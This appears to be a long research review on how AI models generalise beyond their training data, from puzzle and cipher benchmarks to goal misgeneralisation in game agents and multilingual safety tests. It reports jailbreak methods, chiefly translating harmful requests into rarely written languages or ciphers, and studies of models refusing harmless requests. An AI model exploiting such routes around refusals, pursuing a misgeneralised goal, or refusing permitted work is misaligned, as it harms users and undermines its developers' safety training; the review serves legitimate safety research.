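Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on operation F1 followed by F2, then tested it on the reverse order. It got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The order of these operations does not affect the result, so the model could apply them in the order it had learned. Scoring only the answers would therefore have suggested perfect generalisation. When the researchers repeated the test with F2 and an operation that reverses the string, where order does matter, accuracy was zero. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* reports a similar problem. Models that answer without intermediate steps seem to generalise when some test sequences compute the same function as different sequences in the training set, so many published successes may be artefacts of benchmark design.

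The models were equally rigid when lengths changed. A model trained on four-letter strings returned only four letters when given the five-letter string IGLLQ. Models trained on two operations failed on one or three, and when only one was needed, they padded their working to the usual length. Zhao and colleagues also altered the prompt format by inserting a meaningless token or by deleting or replacing tokens. Accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise. Insertions lowered it most, and noise in the letters or operations lowered it more than noise elsewhere in the prompt.

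The models quickly recovered from their failures on new operations once about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data consisted of examples of the new operation. Failures on new letter strings were harder to fix. Fine-tuning helped when its examples closely resembled the test strings, but at an edit distance of three (three single-letter changes), accuracy stayed at its lowest level.

Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. The result for the held-out pair can be read more hopefully: the model had already learned both operations and needed only a few examples to rule out the wrong way of combining them.

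The paper claims more broadly that the distance between training and test data determines whether step-by-step reasoning works. Its supporting theorem resembles the total variation bound. An upper limit of this kind allows for a model failing after a shift but doesn't predict that it will.

### When familiar steps solve unfamiliar problems

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses how step-by-step reasoning can succeed on inputs absent from the training data. Suppose a model has been trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten, and addition. It can compute 7 × 26 by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. Each step is a kind of problem the model was trained on, even though the training and test problems don't overlap.

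They show that the average error of the final answer is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if all its earlier steps had been right. This is ordinary error under distribution shift, except that it depends on the subquestions rather than the original problem, so it is small when the subquestions resemble the training data. The second is the error added when earlier mistakes lead the model to a different last question.

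How fast this cost grows depends on two numbers. Write φ for how strongly the model's answers change when a question changes slightly, and δ for how strongly each new question changes with the questions and answers before it. In most cases, the bound on the cost over K steps is proportional to

1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

For 20 steps, this factor is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, 19 if φδ is 1, and about 4,400 if φδ is 1.5. The factor can be larger than the formula gives when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. If φ or δ has no limit, the final answer can be as wrong as possible even though the model's answer to every single question is close to the right one. Setting a useful limit on φ for a language model seems very hard, because adding the word "not" to a question should often reverse the answer.

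This theory is compatible with the failures on letter puzzles because it assumes that the right breakdown into steps is available and that the model answers each subquestion separately. The letter models wrote the correct intermediate string and the correct remaining operation, but they also read all the earlier text. In training, that text had always appeared with a different second operation, so the last question was unfamiliar. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also reports that models may execute individual steps reliably but struggle to choose between them and move from one to the next.

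Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained open model with 4 billion parameters, to apply five operations to strings of six symbols. At each step the model wrote out the current string and all the remaining operations. After training on about 1,660 three-step problems, it solved 79% of nine-step problems. A version that learned to answer without intermediate steps solved 5%.

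Liang and colleagues also left one operation out of every multi-step training example but kept it in the single-step ones. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the omitted operation.

Even here, the longer problems were harder than their length alone would suggest. The model trained on three-step problems solved 99.3% of new ones. If each step had remained as reliable, it would have solved 98% of the nine-step problems. It solved 79%, which implies the error rate per step rose from about 0.2% to 2.5%, assuming errors are independent. The long list of remaining operations may itself have been unfamiliar to the model.

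Pretraining alone can't explain why this model did so much better than the ones on letter puzzles. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on their puzzles, and on a new combination of familiar operations, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% completely right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%. What the models wrote at each step probably matters more. When Liang and colleagues stopped their model from restating the full problem at each step, its average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Liang and colleagues' training data was also far more varied, since five operations in three steps allow 125 sequences, whereas the letter models saw at most three pairs. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so we can only guess how much the variety contributed.

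### How many combinations are enough

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) measures the effect of variety directly, but in image generators rather than language models. The experiment trains a generator on some combinations of shape and colour, then asks for the missing ones. When each shape appeared in an average of two training combinations, the generator got about 40% of the missing ones right. With four combinations per shape, accuracy was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. The total number of images stayed the same, so the improvement came from the new combinations rather than from more data.

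If a similar threshold held for refusals, training would need far fewer examples. Covering every pairing of 10,000 topics with 100 languages takes a million examples, but covering six languages per topic would take only 60,000. Nobody has shown that it does hold, and the threshold varies even among simple visual skills. When the generator had to combine colour with the number of objects, its accuracy on number rose from 38% to 97% as the share of combinations in training rose from 25% to 75%. When it had to combine shape with number, neither skill improved. Even with 75% of combinations in training, it drew the right shape only 10% of the time, mostly because the objects touched and merged.

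The form of the training examples can matter as much as their number. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) learn how actions change the state of a simple artificial world. In one world, some actions undo others. Models trained to predict the result of one action at a time barely generalised this rule to unseen transitions. When training included pairs of actions with the state in between hidden, accuracy on unseen transitions rose to at least 93%. Accuracy also rose with the number of training transitions that obeyed the rule. But in worlds where repeating an action three, four or five times restored the starting state, the models failed to generalise even after training on sequences of up to eight actions.

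Generalisation also depended on the amount of training. On the undoing rule, a transformer got all the training transitions right after 1,200 training steps but needed about 16,000 to reach 50% accuracy on unseen ones. Someone who stopped training as soon as the model fitted the data would have concluded that there was too little data for it to generalise.

Transfer between two kinds of input can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests three small language models on grid-pattern puzzles. After training on small grids, the models solved between 53% and 69% of small puzzles but only 6% to 24% of large ones. After training on large grids, two of the models scored at most 14 percentage points lower on small grids than on large ones, and the third scored 11 points higher. Training on the harder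 end of a range may therefore be an easy way to improve coverage, at least when developers know which end is harder.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In all these puzzles, a failure means a wrong answer. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system can also fail by keeping its skills in a new setting but using them for the wrong purpose. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible.

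The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game whose levels come from a program. An agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so training did not favor learning one over the other.

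The success rate in the changed game doesn't show much of this, because the coin is often on the agent's route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent picked up the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent trained on 100,000 levels did so only 3.6 percentage points more often, and even that gain may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in a level. The training levels already varied in many other ways, but that variety didn't distinguish the two goals while the coin stayed in the same place.

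In another game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then retrained the mouse with the cheese scattered over larger and larger areas around the corner, and it kept relying on location until the area was quite large. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

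An agent can learn a wrong goal that only partly matches the right one in training. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests.

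Looking inside a system may not reveal which goal it has learned. The CoinRun agent trained alongside a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

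A test of competence would not catch this kind of failure, because the agent is competent but pursues the wrong goal. Making it more capable may even increase the harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead. A better model of the world usually helps it in new situations, but if its goal is wrong, the better model also helps it reach that goal.

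The evidence for language models is much weaker. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a conjecture about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The model competently answered questions that its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. It may have learned to be helpful whatever the request, when its developers wanted it to be helpful within limits. But its training may have rewarded such answers directly, in which case the fault lay in the reward. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which answers the training rewarded, as they do in CoinRun. The letter models are only loosely comparable, because they often carried out the wrong operation flawlessly but could hardly be said to have a goal.

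### From small models to large ones

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to drawing conclusions about reasoning models from the letter puzzles. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, and he doubts that its behaviour is good evidence about models with billions. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) gives him some support, reporting that reasoning improved markedly above about 1.6 billion parameters. The models it compared also had different training data, so size may not be the whole explanation.

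The current version of Zhao and colleagues' paper answers part of this objection. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, and all of them failed in much the same way. Larger pretrained models were fragile too. With 5% noise in the prompts, Llama 3 8B fell from 100% to 32% correct and Qwen3 14B to 10%. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on letter strings lacks most of what pretraining gives a language model of the same size. The pretrained models had that background, but they were then fine-tuned on about 3 million examples of a very narrow task, which may have taught them to treat every prompt alike. A frontier model is trained on far more kinds of problem, at many lengths and in many formats.

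Goedecke also argues that the puzzles test computation, not reasoning, because each has one correct procedure, whereas a reasoning model may try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The letter puzzles therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can recover from a bad step. This also matters for the theory, because a model that catches its own errors may stop them from accumulating. Liang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and search out of their analysis, although developers use both to train or run reasoning models.

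His remaining complaint is that people also reason badly outside their own field, so it is unfair to call a model's reasoning a mirage for doing the same. This is a reasonable objection to the title, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a safety guarantee. A failure rate of one in a hundred is too high for some uses even if a person would do no better. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* is worded more carefully. Its results fit the view that the models learned only their training distribution, but correct and incorrect answers alone can't show that a model lacks abstract reasoning.

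Goedecke's objections apply more to the size of these effects than to their causes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues changed only where the coin appeared during training, so they could attribute the change in behaviour to the coin's position. Observing a finished commercial model doesn't allow such a direct comparison. But the amounts of data that made the difference (2% of levels, six combinations per shape, one fine-tuning example in 6,700) come from particular tasks and networks, so they can't be used to estimate how many unusual examples a frontier model would need in its safety training, or how often it would fail without them.

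## Tests of finished models on rare versions of familiar tasks

Researchers can't change a finished model's training data, so they change its inputs instead. They take a task the model does well, write a version that follows the same logic but appears much less often in ordinary text, and compare the model's accuracy on the two. If the versions are equally hard, a lower score on the rare one suggests that the model learned something narrower than the task. That condition is difficult to meet because rare versions are often harder for reasons besides their rarity. Researchers also have to guess how rare a version was in the training data, usually from public web text.

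### Common and uncommon ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "The door is open" becomes "Gur qbbe vf bcra". With a shift of 12, it becomes "Ftq paad ue abqz". To read either message, we move every letter back by the shift, so a program that decodes one can decode the other after we change one number. But people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and hardly anyone uses 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, because tutorials use them as examples.

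McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 messages in such ciphers, along with the shift and one example sentence with its encoding. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. Difficulty can't easily explain this gap, since a shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3. With the common shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words, but only 13% of unlikely ones.

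Writing out the steps helps models decode shift ciphers, but it also makes larger shifts harder, because the model has to count further through the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses this to separate the effect of a shift's frequency from that of its difficulty. A shift of 13 is common but takes many steps, so the two should push accuracy in opposite directions. The paper finds that both affect accuracy, as does the probability of the answer, which moved GPT-4's accuracy between 26% and 70%.

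McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). Rare tasks had given GPT-4 much more trouble, but in this test o1 did nearly as well on them as on common tasks. The gap between common and rare answers was smaller than GPT-4's, but o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. o1 is now about two years old, and its successors probably do better. A model that can run code may avoid the problem altogether, because the same short program decodes every shift.

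### Facts with few documents

Step-by-step reasoning helps with ciphers because the model can work out the answer from the rule, but an obscure person's birthday can't be worked out that way. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers removed some of them and trained a smaller model on the rest. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

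*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from popular to obscure subjects in GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Even for the most popular group of subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly, and it answered only 16% of questions about the best-known academic subjects correctly. Many facts about a famous person can be obscure, so a subject's popularity is only a rough measure of how often the training data contains the answer.

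Better reasoning does little to fix this. OpenAI published results on SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions, when it introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, answered 62.5% correctly, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model that was very good at mathematics, answered 15%. Larger models store more facts, so the gap has presumably shrunk, but the most practical remedy is to let the model look things up. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on the pretraining data. Accuracy then depends on whether the search finds the right page, which may also be harder for obscure subjects.

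### Altered rules and altered numbers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested models on familiar tasks with a rule changed. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Across all 11 tasks, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 generally did worse under the changed rules, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). Wu and colleagues also asked simple control questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 had less trouble with bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than with bases 9 and 11, so the familiarity of a base mattered as well as whether it differed from the usual base 10.

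The models that did best under the usual rules tended to do best under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the models' skill transferred, and they describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4, which was the most accurate model on ordinary spatial problems but lost the most accuracy when the rules changed. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic without closing it.

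A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a smaller change. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, into templates, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Many small open models lost several percentage points, but GPT-4o scored 94.9%, close to its 95.2% on the original test. The researchers then added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as one saying that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63%, and the reasoning model o1-preview's fell from 95% to 77%.

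Later tests changed problems so that the familiar method no longer worked. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) did this to hard competition problems, and o1-mini's accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan et al., 2025) changed a phrase in elementary-school questions and reported performance losses of up to 60% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Changing only the numbers barely lowered the best models' accuracy, but many of them still applied a well-known solution to a problem that only looked like the original. Some of the altered problems were also harder than the originals, and these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

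### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Sometimes a test makes the correct answer impossible. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to about zero.

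Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the 32,767 moves needed for 15 disks exceeded the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so any answer to them would have scored zero. Models could write a short program that prints the disk moves when Lawsen asked for one. But these problems don't explain every failure. Ten disks need only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limits, and some models' accuracy had already collapsed at that size. Before calling a low score a failure to generalise, testers need to check that a correct answer exists and that the model has room to write it.

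### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026. It tests novelty more directly, because its designers built the games to be unfamiliar. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%.

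The score is not the share of games solved. For each level it is

(human actions / model actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs four times as many actions as this player gets 6% for the level. If its successor needs only twice as many, it gets 25%, although it has not solved anything new. Part of any rise in the score may therefore come from more efficient play.

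Even so, scores have risen substantially. The scores below come from The Decoder, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last row comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Score in the standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
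| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% |

Early failures resembled those on altered problems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used AI coding tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy the foundation had written for each public game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and looked for a ball and a paddle. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out by its sixth move that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two.

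The test set-up may have contributed to this last failure, which looks like an inability to combine familiar parts. The official harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of cd82, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

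The difference is even larger for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with the other harness.

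François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but not harnesses built for the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University illustrates why. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained a strategy that did not carry over, whereas a better memory is useful in almost any game. Astra's 99.9% is therefore good evidence of what the model can do with its memory intact, but 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing it with other companies' models.

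### Broader skill or wider coverage

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet had expected any rapid improvement to represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence. The way the newer models play supports this view. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. It is hard to see how a model could do this well by recalling stored solutions.

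Anthropic has also claimed progress in robotics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained to do. The developer's word is weaker evidence than a public record of the training data, and the model could have been trained on closely related tasks. Still, if the claim is right, practice on grid games would not easily explain the improvement.

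The alternative explanation is that training now covers this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. The older ARC tests, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, show how well a model can do with narrow training. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks. The same approach solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. Large models had also become familiar with the format. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, notes that models used the correct mapping from numbers to colours without being told it.

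The most informative comparison so far uses Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from one genre of game.

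Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite its much lower overall score. Kamradt is right that a single game is weak evidence, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader but smaller gains. Both explanations are probably partly true. Practice on many kinds of puzzle could teach a model a general habit of exploring and testing guesses, which would help most in games that resemble the practice.

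Better tests could separate the two effects. Researchers could write games in several new genres after a model is finished, check that people find them as hard as ARC-AGI-3, and measure how quickly the improvement shrinks as the games become less like the published ones. A broad skill would improve scores by similar amounts in every genre. Researchers could also keep the mechanics familiar and vary only how they combine, as Ning's results suggest. Training two models that differ only in whether their data includes puzzle games, then comparing them on the new genres, would separate the effects most clearly, but it would be expensive.

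### Wrong answers and harmful answers

Even a perfect score would not be enough for a safety guarantee. By the rule of three, a model that solved all 135 of 135 randomly drawn games might still fail on up to 2.2% of the collection they came from, and it could fail far more often on kinds of game that are rare in that collection. Being able to work out a game's rules also doesn't show whether the model follows its safety training while playing.

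Unfamiliar inputs can also make a model less dangerous. To help with a harmful request in an uncommon cipher, a model has to decode the request, fail to refuse it and give a competent answer. GPT-4 failed to decode the request more than 97% of the time. Failure to understand the request may also explain some of the differences between models in how often they answer harmful requests in rare languages, since confused answers are seldom useful.

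This protection disappears as models improve. Suppose an older model decodes 3% of harmful messages in a rare cipher and refuses half of those, so it complies with 1.5% of all the messages. A newer model that decodes 90% and refuses 95% of those complies with 4.5%. The newer model refuses more reliably but complies three times as often because it understands far more of the messages. The most dangerous inputs may therefore be moderately rare ones, familiar enough for the model to handle competently but too unfamiliar for its safety training to carry over well.

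A model's incompetence prevents only harms that require skill. A model that misreads an unfamiliar drug label may recommend a lethal dose, and an agent that doesn't recognise a company's database may delete the wrong records.

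## Fine-tuning experiments on how safe behaviour carries over

Because pretraining covers many kinds of input that safety training does not, a model's abilities may extend to inputs where its refusals don't. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety-trained models still gave harmful answers. They did not expect bigger models to solve the problem, because a bigger model also becomes competent on more kinds of input. (They proposed a second cause too, a conflict between training to follow instructions and training to refuse, which can produce failures even on familiar inputs.)

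Languages offer a convenient test because translating a request preserves its meaning, and the amount of web text in a language roughly indicates how much pretraining data it has. If the hypothesis is right, the model should refuse harmful requests less often in languages that have little text on the web but that it can still use.

### Refusals in rarely written languages

The early results fit the hypothesis well. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating harmful requests into rarely written languages raised the rate of successful attacks from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the model was GPT-4 and that the rate stayed below 15% for widely written languages. The 79% is generous because it includes every request for which any of several translations worked. The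 highest rate for a single language was about 53%.

Recent tests have mostly found smaller gaps between languages. Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's on average, and that results in every language came within about 10–15% of those in English. Acceptable answers had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the gap may reflect incompetence rather than unsafe behaviour. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best other language, by 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

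In the joint test, human reviewers and an automatic judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the safety gap. If a multilingual study relies on an unchecked judge, the differences it finds may therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small test in which Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but 35 to the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3% of 375). Tagalog had the fewest, with five, and chance alone would produce a difference that large from English about 3% of the time. But a 1-billion-parameter model labelled the answers, and no native speakers checked them. The model's true rate of unsafe answers in English is also above zero, since Angell and colleagues got harmful answers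 to English requests from it by sampling many times.

The largest recent comparison contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that models fail most in the languages rarest in their training data. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models at various sampling settings, for 61 configurations in total. They gave each configuration 315 requests in ten languages and collected ten answers each time. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, failed most in English. Across the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

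Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali and found confused answers in only 2.2% of cases, too few to account for the difference. When they read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that did worst in English, they found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the rarer language. They have no explanation for this pattern, but it agrees with the results of Neuwinger and colleagues, in which translation made Olmo 3.1 less safe and Llama 3.3 safer.

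To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from the statistics of school exams. They modelled the probability of a safe answer as

σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The model's overall safety is θ, and δ is how much that changes in a given language. On the other side are the difficulty of the request in English (β), the general difficulty of the language (γ), and whatever difficulty remains for this particular request in this particular language (τ). The factor α says how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

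The term τ identifies failures that averages for a model or a language would not show. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests were still harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons stood out more than requests about discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few extreme values came from mistranslations, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car".

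*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looks inside models for the signal that accompanies refusals in English. For harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most combinations of language and model. The paper concludes that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to a refusal. However, a model could refuse through a different signal in Swahili, so these measurements need to be checked against the models' answers.

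Safety training can also carry over too strongly. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless prompts in rarely used scripts, while others gave unsafe answers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says only that safety training *can* degrade in rarer languages. That caution fits the evidence, because mismatched generalisation describes some models well, but a language's rarity does not determine how safely a given model will answer in it.

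### Behaviour tied to an incidental feature

None of these language tests changed the training data, so they cannot show which examples caused a failure. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced a different kind of failure to the training data in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a chunk also share a format or phrase, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever it sees that format or phrase.

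Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its data, shows how this happens. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts trained it to push back on mistaken users. Around 250 of these prompts asked when someone had invented a thing they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the correct reply was a denial. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. The 250 examples were equally consistent with "deny false claims about inventors" and "deny claims about inventors in this format", much as the CoinRun agent's training levels were consistent with two possible goals.

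Murray and colleagues retrained the model on different mixtures of training data to confirm the cause. It denied fewer true claims when they removed some of the 250 examples or added questions about true inventions with ordinary answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the problem was easy to fix once they knew the cause.

A few training examples can change how a model answers questions those examples don't cover. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples taught it that the Allen Institute for AI was its developer, yet the model sometimes said that the institute had also developed other companies' models. A few examples of refusing to give technical details of the iPhone 13 led it to refuse many kinds of harmless questions about that phone.

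To find such cases without knowing the training data, Murray and colleagues built an automatic search. It starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large collection of prompt features, such as "asks for a yes or no" or "is about cars". A language model writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five randomly chosen features, and a judge scores how badly the tested model's answers show the fault, from 0 to 100. Features that appear in high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. The researchers run about 15 searches in parallel, each for up to 20 rounds, and keep the worst cases.

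The table shows how many of the 75 prompts kept for each model and fault produced a clear failure.

| Model | Contradicts a correct user | Refuses a harmless request | Focuses on the task and ignores the user's distress or other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 63% |
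| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 100% |

The search keeps the worst prompts it can find, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A score of 100% means the search easily found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. But the failures weren't due only to the exact wording of the prompts. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the models still typically failed tens of percent of the time.

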